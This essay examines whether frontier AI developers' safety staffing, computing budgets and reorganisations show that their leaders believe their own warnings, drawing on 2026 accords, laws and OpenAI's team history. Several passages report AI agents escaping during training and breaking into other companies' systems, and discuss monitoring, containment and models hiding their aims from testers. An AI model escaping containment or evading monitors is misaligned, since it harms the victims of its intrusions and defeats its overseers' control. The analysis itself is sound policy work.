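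A developer that doubted the warnings might still fund the work at the bottom of the table, because the study measured links with capability, not commercial value. Fair treatment of different groups hardly improves as models become more capable, yet a bank that uses a model to approve loans will insist on it because discrimination is illegal. A developer might likewise make its model resist tricks only to avoid embarrassing headlines.

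Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is more revealing, because it can make the model less useful to honest biologists, and a leader who does it thoroughly gives up some sales to them. But he may be worried about a terrorist attack and the lawsuits that would follow, rather than about extinction or loss of human control. The work is therefore good evidence that he takes misuse seriously, but weaker evidence that he believes his other warnings.

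Safety work reveals the most about executives' beliefs when it has little value unless a model might one day escape human control. Examples include research on whether a model could hide its aims from its testers, methods for supervising systems that understand more than their supervisors, and plans for shutting down a model that resists. Customers rarely ask for such work years in advance.

Suppose a developer has 300 safety staff who cost $1 million each. Private benefits recover $0.9 million per person for 250 of them, but only $0.1 million per person for the other 50, who study loss of control. A developer that doubted the warnings would lose $25 million on the 250 and $45 million on the 50. The smaller group is a sixth of the headcount but accounts for 64% of the loss, so its size is much better evidence than total headcount of whether executives believe their warnings.

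Safety work can lose this value as evidence when the danger it addresses stops being hypothetical. In 2016, hardly any customer would have paid for research on containing an AI program that broke into other people's computers. By autumn 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, and the companies faced angry victims and worried buyers. A developer that doubted the warnings would now fund containment as ordinary product safety. Outsiders who want evidence of belief have to look for work on failures that haven't happened yet, or check who was working on containment before it was needed.

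Whether a company publishes its safety findings is also evidence of what its leaders believe. A leader who feared catastrophe would want rivals to have good safety methods, since a rival's runaway model could kill him too, while one who doubted the warnings would rather keep a useful method secret as long as it helped sales. Publishing is imperfect evidence, because papers also attract recruits, but giving competitors a technique that customers would have paid for is hard to explain as marketing.

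### When everybody has to have a team

Safety staff also produce records, which can protect a company in court. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and months of test results will help the developer show that it did. But a memo warning of that very attack, written before the model's release, would be the hospital's best evidence. A developer that doubted the warnings would therefore want plenty of test results on file but few frank warnings, so frank internal warnings are better evidence of concern than extensive test records.

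Laws increase the value of these records. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, release summaries of their risk assessments with new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The fine for each violation can reach $1 million, about what one safety employee costs for a year. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. If 200 safety staff reduced the chance of such a fine by ten percentage points, the expected saving would be about $200 million, roughly what they cost for a year.

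Neither law sets a minimum number of safety staff. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest, since companies that sign its safety chapter promise to allocate appropriate people, money and computing power to managing the risks. xAI signed that chapter in 2025, but a year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

The American government has now explicitly asked for safety teams. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

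The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced some. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to set up their own team and bring in an outside auditor to "monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to announce by that day how they will introduce controls to stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee meet to review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

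The signatories' leaders range from Amodei, who thinks AI could destroy humanity, to Huang of Nvidia, who has compared it to a microwave oven. If all six companies keep the pledge, each will have an internal safety team by New Year's Day. Believers and doubters will then have acted alike, which is called pooling, and nobody will be able to tell from Nvidia's team whether Huang has changed his mind.

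If the law requires safety staff, a large enough team can still be evidence that a leader believes the warnings. In the earlier illustration, an insincere leader would employ up to 250 safety staff in order to be believed. Suppose a law now forces every developer to employ 50. He has to employ those 50 anyway, so he would still be willing to add up to 250 more to be believed, and a team becomes evidence of belief only above 300. Outsiders should therefore subtract the required staff before drawing any conclusion.

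The White House pledge sets no minimum team size, so it may explain very little of a company's safety staffing. Two people with other duties might count as an internal team. Teams that existed before September 2026 are still as useful as evidence as they were, because the accord can't explain why a company hired people years earlier. If a signatory still had no team in January, that would also be evidence, because the company would have broken a promise to the president to avoid a trivial expense.

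### Are staffed offices only for show?

American employers faced a similar demand after 1964, when the Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises the sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on how they responded. Edelman found that organisations are left to work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. Organisations often respond by creating a new office or job, and others copy any response that survives a challenge in court.

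Edelman and two co-authors extended the argument in a 1999 study of internal grievance procedures. Employers came to believe having a procedure would protect them from liability, however little it did to reduce discrimination. Some judges then began to treat the procedure as evidence of compliance, which made the belief partly true.

The White House accord has all three features. The phrase "monitor model safety" is vague, the pledges concern teams and meetings rather than results, and the companies are free to withdraw. If Edelman is right, safety offices should appear quickly, look alike and spread whether or not they make anyone safer.

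The reasons companies give for such offices can change too. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 organisations and found that new employment laws had led them to set up departments for personnel, safety, benefits and preventing discrimination. Over time, middle managers stopped connecting these departments with the law and justified them on purely economic grounds. If AI companies behave similarly, they may eventually justify a safety team as good for business, whether it began because a founder feared AI or because a lawyer worried about legal risk. A company's current explanation of its safety team is therefore a poor guide to why it set up the team.

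An office set up for legal cover may still do its job. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested this for measures meant to bring more women and black people into management. They combined annual reports that 708 private American workplaces sent to the government between 1971 and 2002 with interviews about when each workplace adopted seven kinds of measure. They then compared each workplace before and after adopting a measure, controlling for national trends, lawsuits, local labour markets and other influences.

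| Measure | White women, % of managers | Black women, % of managers | Black men, % of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7 → 17.1 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Diversity committee | 23.0 → 26.2 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Diversity training for managers | 19.4 → 19.4 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0 → 16.8 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.2 |

The first figure in each pair is the average when workplaces adopted the measure, and the second is the estimated average with it in place. Making particular people responsible helped all three groups, whereas training and ratings had mixed or negligible effects. Training worked better in workplaces that also had a responsible person, committee or plan. In a later study, Kim, Kalev and Dobbin argued that task forces succeed because they involve managers in finding solutions instead of treating them as the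 problem.

The gains were small, and the data can't show whether anyone rose beyond the lowest ranks of management. Employers weren't assigned measures at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. To check for this, Kalev and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the workplaces that ever adopted a given measure, and got similar results.

They also noted reasons to think that employers adopted such measures as "window dressing" or as protection against lawsuits. If so, some of these offices achieved something even though the people who paid for them had other motives. Similarly, a safety team may prevent real harm even if its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary.

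Some scholars had argued that the first organisations to adopt a practice are the most committed to it. Kalev and colleagues looked separately at the first 15%, 25% and 40% of adopters and found that the measures worked no better for these early adopters. Perhaps they were no more committed than the rest, or perhaps commitment mattered little once somebody was assigned the job. The first explanation would slightly weaken the case for trusting developers that hired safety researchers early.

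Agreeing to federal rules also had less effect than being inspected. Employers that took government contracts became subject to extra anti-discrimination rules, but saw no direct gain in diversity. After the government reviewed an employer's compliance, the odds that a manager was a white woman or a black man rose by about 8%. The December pledges don't include government inspections, so the pressure would have to come from the companies' own auditors.

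The comparison with AI has limits. Anyone can count the women in management each year, whereas a safety team's greatest success would be a disaster that never happened, so a useless team could go unnoticed for much longer. The study also recorded only whether a workplace had diversity staff, so it can't show whether 300 people achieve more than 30. And a diversity officer who asks a manager to interview more candidates takes up a few hours of the company's time, while a safety team that asks for a three-month delay could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars. An employer who was indifferent to diversity could therefore easily let the officer succeed, but a chief executive who thought the warnings were nonsense would have a strong reason to overrule the safety team.

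## Could a leader who believes the warnings keep the safety team small?

Olson saw "a disturbing imbalance" in the small safety staffs of the frontier developers. But a leader who believes the warnings might still keep the team small, which weakens the imbalance as evidence of insincerity. He might think that research won't help, or that the danger is distant or easy to fix. He might also be unable to find good people, prefer to give the work to ordinary research teams, or fear that extra caution would hand the lead to a careless rival.

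A leader who doesn't believe the warnings can also give any of these reasons. A reason therefore deserves credit only if it leads us to expect something, besides a small team, that outsiders can check.

### Leaders who expect research to fail, or not to be needed

A person can think catastrophe is likely and still see little point in safety research. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technical safety research does more harm than good. A commenter asked whether AI companies should therefore spend less of their budgets on safety. The reply was that the answer depends on what "work on safety" means, because engineers in other industries start by narrowing what a machine is for, where it will run and who will use it.

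Doubts about current safety research are fairly common among experts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned two of the main approaches, studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The reviewers presumably wanted better research rather than less, but a leader who shared their doubts could conclude that hiring another 200 researchers would be a waste.

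A leader who believes the warnings could keep the safety team small if he thought safety research was unlikely to work, but he should then put his effort into other precautions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had studied alignment for many years, decided by 2024 that research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned to campaigning for an international halt to frontier AI development. A chief executive who agreed could restrict what his models are sold for, delay the most dangerous training runs or lobby hard for binding limits. If he calls research hopeless but trains the next model on schedule, his view of research explains the small team but not the decision to keep training. If he also dismisses every other precaution as hopeless, no evidence could count against his claim to believe the warnings.

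Musk has come close to saying that the problem has a simple answer. When he launched xAI in 2023, he suggested that an extremely curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. If he is right, a handful of engineers might be enough. But a leader with a solution that needs few people should be able to describe it, test it on existing models and hire more people if it fails. He should also want rivals to use it.

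*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best". It also suggests he no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that replace them are conscious and intelligent. If so, Musk could sincerely believe that AI might end humanity and still spend little on preventing it, because staffing depends on what a leader wants as well as what he believes.

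A leader might also think the danger is too far away to hire for yet. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng wasn't warning anybody, but a leader who did warn people, and who expected trouble in 2060, could sincerely put off hiring because that was so far away. We would then expect this leader to give distant dates in public and to say what would prompt the company to start hiring.

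In autumn 2026, executives were saying the danger was close. Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months and that Musk said the danger was "very significant at this point". A leader who calls the danger close when he wants a law can't reasonably justify a small safety team by calling it remote.

### A shortage of qualified people

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, argued for years that a lack of skilled people held back work on AI risk more than a lack of money did. Published counts of the field may also overstate the supply of skilled people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed 25 full-time staff at CFI, a research centre, but someone who worked there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing very powerful AI.

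If a company badly wants safety researchers but can't find them, its vacancies will stay open for months and it will raise the pay it offers. It will probably also retrain some of its own engineers and fund universities to teach more people. A developer that has never offered safety researchers the kind of pay Meta offered capability researchers in 2025 can't blame the labour market for its small safety team.

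A company that wants more safety staff should also try to keep the people it has. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety in its chatbot Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject. This is one side of a court case, but if Kim is right, xAI wasn't acting like a company that badly wanted people who cared about safety.

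If the leader alone decides who is qualified, no one can refute his claim that qualified people are scarce, because he can always set the standard above the latest applicant. Outsiders could test the claim if the company published how many safety jobs it had tried to fill, for how long and at what pay.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

After xAI's safety team left, Musk said that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at his company "everyone's job is safety". He said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either.

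Musk is right that a separate department can be for show. A company can also do a lot of safety work with few safety staff, because a count of specialists misses engineers who do it part-time. Any developer that combines its teams will become harder to judge by headcount, as OpenAI did when it merged safety with research in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

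But if ordinary teams do the safety work, their engineers should be able to describe it, they should have time set aside for it, and some releases should be late because an engineer found a problem. Former xAI employees described something very different. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one of them said "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

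Former employees may hold grudges, and much of this criticism concerned sexual images rather than extinction. But the Future of Life Institute found no xAI papers on extreme risks, so there is little sign that the missing specialists' work had moved to other teams. The comparison with Tesla doesn't help much, because independent testers crash its cars and publish the results, so buyers don't need to know how the company is organised.

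Making every employee responsible for safety becomes an excuse if nobody can name a safety task that any of them has to do, because no failure is then any particular employee's fault.

### Does the race justify a small team?

Anthropic has argued that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company instead wants a system that would let labs in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. The State of AI noted that many people read this position as self-serving. Musk also says his company must build powerful AI before others do, although Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason.

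This is an argument against stopping, and it supports a small safety team only if the leader also thinks that safety staff would lose him the lead. New recruits would hardly do that, since 100 more at $1 million each would cost about 0.25% of what Anthropic was spending on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The argument is stronger if the company has to staff the team with researchers who would otherwise be improving its models.

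In an example with invented figures, a company has a 50% chance of beating its only rival to superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company wins and 40% if the rival does. Moving 100 researchers to safety lowers the company's chance of winning to 45%.

| Case | Company's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
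| 100 move and help a lot | 45% | 15% | 40% | 28.8% |
| 100 move and help a little | 45% | 19% | 40% | 30.6% |

The break-even point is a catastrophe risk of about 17.8% if the company wins. If moving the 100 researchers to safety work would bring the risk below that, a leader who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should move them, even though his rival is twice as dangerous. If the rival's risk were also 20%, the leader should move them even if they helped only a little. So the race justifies a small safety team only if the leader thinks his rival is much more dangerous and the extra researchers would achieve little.

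Someone who dislikes the race but feels trapped in it should welcome limits that bind everybody, and there is some evidence of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

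Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. Labs rarely share their loss curves, so the exchange is slightly better evidence than another essay would be. But neither company had yet given anything up by agreeing to a limit.

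Amodei published his call for a slowdown while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was examining Anthropic's internal data, a review that took about 11 weeks between August and October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because AI was helping. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

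METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges significant uncertainty in its estimate, and progress on messier tasks may have been slower. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of sincerity, because leaders who believe their warnings and leaders who don't can both have reason to speed up.

A leader who believes the warnings and one who doesn't should differ in what they do with a lead. A leader who races so that he can be careful later eventually has to give up some of his lead to be careful. OpenAI paused training because of a finding under its own safety rules, according to an Axios headline listed in the newsletter The Signal in August 2026. If a lab can pause for a while and remain near the front, its leader can take at least some precautions and still compete.

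The racing argument can't be refuted if a leader says he must hurry whether he is behind and has to catch up or ahead and might be overtaken. He could make it testable by saying in advance how large a lead would persuade him to move researchers to safety work.

### Counting people when AI does the research

Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of effort, because safety researchers now direct AI agents that do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes giving Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest benchmark was the weak supervisor's performance alone, and the highest was the strong model's when trained on correct answers.

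Together, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

If a safety employee costs $1 million a year, a company could fund about 55 such projects for the same money. A leader who believed the warnings might therefore buy computing power instead of recruiting. But this also makes a shortage of researchers a weaker excuse for doing little safety work than it was in 2024, at least on problems with a clear score.

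It's hard to say how much more each person now gets done. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

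On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published a broader measure, which estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also described its methods so that other labs could use them (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

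The scale came from Epoch AI, where Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal R&D. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, listed about 15,000 tasks, and organised them under a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned an automation level. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached level AL5.

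The most obvious weakness is that Claude was judging Claude's contribution. The task list also came from July, so the comparison with February may miss work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July. Anthropic calls the measure a prototype and accepts that comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent checks.

Leading a task is also different from having a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. They tested only one discovery, but the result is a good reason not to read 26% as the share of Anthropic's researchers that Claude could replace.

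AI may help capability researchers more than safety researchers, because agents do best on tasks with clear scores, and many safety problems lack them. If so, the safety share of researchers may no longer reflect a company's priorities. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and 300 capability researchers, and AI doubles the safety group's output and quadruples the capability group's. Safety is still 25% of the headcount but has fallen to about 14% of the output. A company could reverse that by giving its safety researchers more computing power, so outsiders also need to know how it divides its computing. Anthropic has begun to disclose this.

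People are still needed to check what AI has done. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. Doubling the number of reviewers would barely change the company's headcount but could double the number of suspicious cases people read.

### Combining both kinds of error

Judging leaders' sincerity by the size of their safety teams can produce false positives, when a doubter has a large team, and false negatives, when a believer has a small one. To see how much team size can still show, suppose that 50 of 100 leaders are sincere, and that 60% of the sincere leaders and 40% of the insincere ones have large teams. These percentages are made up, since nobody knows the real ones.

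| | Large team | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere leaders | 30 | 20 |
| Insincere leaders | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that a leader in this column is sincere | 60% | 40% |

Seeing a large team raises the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to 60%, and seeing a small one lowers it to 40%. Team size is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. An observer who started at 80% would move to about 86% after seeing a large team or 73% after seeing a small one.

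We can learn far more by checking a leader's explanation. Suppose 15 of the 20 sincere leaders with small teams also act as we'd expect from their explanation, such as by advertising well-paid safety jobs for months or accepting a binding limit. Only 6 of the 30 insincere ones do, because these actions are expensive. A leader with a small team who passes this check is then about 71% likely to be sincere, and one who fails is about 17% likely to be. If all 50 leaders only recite an explanation, the chance that any one of them is sincere stays at 40%.

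It would also help to count only staff whose work has little commercial value, such as those studying loss of control. Perhaps half of sincere leaders and a tenth of insincere ones would have a large team of this kind. Under those assumptions, finding such a team would raise the chance that a leader is sincere from 50% to about 83%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 36%, because many sincere leaders would lack one too.

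A second piece of evidence, if it were as strong as the headcount and independent of it, would raise the chance that the leader believes the warnings from 60% to 69%. But a large safety team and a glossy report about that team may both be funded from the same publicity budget, in which case the report adds almost no evidence.

Better evidence will probably have to come from outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. If other developers did the same, evaluators could count each company's safety staff by one definition and check whether the safety vacancies were real. They would also need to be free to publish what they found. Anthropic let METR report its main conclusions about risk in November, but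 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

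## Do safety teams last, and can they change decisions?

Even an accurate count of safety staff describes only one moment. A company that can stop paying their salaries next quarter has committed itself to very little. Suppose a leader who doubts the warnings wants to look careful until a share sale in six months. He could hire 300 safety staff at $1 million a year each, spend $150 million and then dismiss them. If a contract or a law made him keep them for five years, he would spend $1.5 billion. A leader who expected a catastrophe would mind the five-year commitment much less, because he would want the work done anyway.

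The staff's authority also matters. If those 300 people could hold back a model that would bring in $500 million a month, a two-month delay would postpone $1 billion of sales, more than three times their annual cost. An executive who doubted the warnings might gladly pay the salaries but would hate to lose control of the launch date. He would prefer a team that had little computing power, saw only finished models, and could only give advice. Such a team might do some good, but it could exist mainly for display.

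In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. A commenter on leopold's forum post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* asked whether senior managers would listen if the team decided that OpenAI should stop working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wrote that otherwise "the safety team is just along for the ride".

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because many of its former staff have talked to reporters and insiders testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Outsiders know much less about how other developers treat their safety teams, so a poor record at OpenAI doesn't mean its rivals have done better.

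### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. It had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that the company had no way to stop such a system from "going rogue". OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

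The computing power given to safety research was potentially a much stronger signal than the team's payroll, because it can't also be used to train the next product or serve customers, and a company can't increase it by changing people's job titles.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%. It received a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the researchers asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

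OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. The company then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs.

The promise was vague enough that OpenAI might have claimed to be keeping it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A small first-year budget would have been consistent with the pledge under the last schedule. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute to the work, so the company could have counted computing power used by other teams. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

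OpenAI's promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so even if kept in full, it would have mattered less as the company's supply grew. If the supply grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. If they are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would mean the executives either never meant the promise or never arranged to keep it.

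Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement and devoted their own careers to the work, so the episode is good evidence that they were worried. It is much weaker evidence that Altman was, because he let the company make the promise and was running it when managers turned down the team's requests. He may have believed in the danger but cared more about other uses of the chips.

A headcount would not have shown any of this, because the researchers were still employed while they were short of computing power, and those who accepted new jobs at the company remained employed after the team no longer existed.

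### What happened to the other teams

OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other groups.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling superintelligence | Closed in May 2024; about 25 people told they would move |
| AGI Readiness | Policies to prepare the company and society | Closed in October 2024; other teams absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Closed by February 2026; seven people moved |
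| Safety Systems | Safeguards and testing for models | Came under a joint head of research and safety in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Some of these changes are more informative than others. Mission Alignment existed to promote OpenAI's goal of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Moving seven people out of a team with that job probably made little difference to the risk of catastrophe, so it tells us little about whether executives fear one.

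OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage led. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Brundage was leaving the company. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, they closed the team while agreeing with its main conclusion. People can believe a warning and still fail to act on it, so closing a safety team doesn't prove that executives disbelieve their own warnings.

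In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

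A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, and that the company called the change streamlining before going public. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

The Financial Times's account and OpenAI's are closer than they sound. Both describe senior staff taking charge of separate subjects, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team, which Engadget understood to be the only change. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

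People still disagree about whether a group of specialists without its own head is a team. By 2025, OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams, and the group had lost two leaders. The 2026 change may therefore have been smaller than the headlines suggested, but it's hard to find a long period in which Preparedness was stable.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that the team existed for show. A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to display its safety department, so a cynical executive would probably have kept the name and a well-known leader until after the sale. But he might have thought investors cared more about a simple organisation focused on ChatGPT.

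### Integration or a cut?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for putting safety staff and researchers together. In their reply to Leike's criticisms in 2024, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted to put more effort into testing current models and less into theories about controlling future ones. Someone who works alongside the people training a model can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team that sees the model only before its release may not find it until a launch date has been set.

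The events of summer 2026 support this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, months before any customer could have used them, so a safety department that examined only finished products could not have stopped them.

But integration also creates a conflict of interest, because the manager who wants the model finished also manages the people who might object. Constantin also pointed out that no single team now has the whole picture. For example, a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist might each find a model acceptable without either noticing that it had become much harder to monitor. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain would notice, but that is a lot to expect of one person who also has a department to run.

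Outsiders could tell whether a safety team was integrated or cut by tracking its researchers and their work. If it was integrated, most of the researchers should be studying the same questions a year later, with at least as much computing power, and should be able to take an objection to the board without permission from the head of research. If it was cut, some would move into product work, the company would not replace those who left, and it would probably first drop the questions that matter to no customer.

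Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, he included people who write the rules for how models should behave and people who carry out investigations. That broad definition helps explain why his figure is so much higher than McAleese's estimate of 15 technical safety researchers. Kolter also said that other teams were continuing "some" of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which could mean nearly all of it or very little.

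After the agents' escape, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure computing systems before other paused work. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Monitoring is a very different use of computing power from the one OpenAI promised in 2023, and even a developer that doubted the warnings might have adopted it after its agents had attacked another company. Still, these steps suggest that safety staff were better placed to get resources in August 2026 than Superalignment had been in early 2024.

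### What resignations are evidence of

A safety researcher who resigns in protest may give up a great deal of pay and shares, so the resignation is good evidence of what the researcher believes. It is evidence of the chief executive's beliefs only if the researcher saw or heard something that revealed them.

Leike's reasons for leaving came from his own experience. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and five of Kahn's sources supported him. His complaint about priorities would be valid whether the executives privately dismissed the danger or feared it and kept putting products first. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he gave up less than someone who leaves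 the industry.

At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Those who refused to sign would lose the shares too. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Until then, former employees had a financial reason to stay quiet, so their silence was almost no evidence of whether they were satisfied. Because they risked their shares by criticising the company openly, doing so was unusually strong evidence that they meant it.

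Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing trust in its leaders, estimated that nearly half of its AGI safety staff, about 14 of 30 people, had left by that August. He told Fortune (2024) that he didn't think they had coordinated and described them as "individually giving up". That many departures are harder to dismiss than one angry letter, although Kokotajlo was a critic and the figures were his own.

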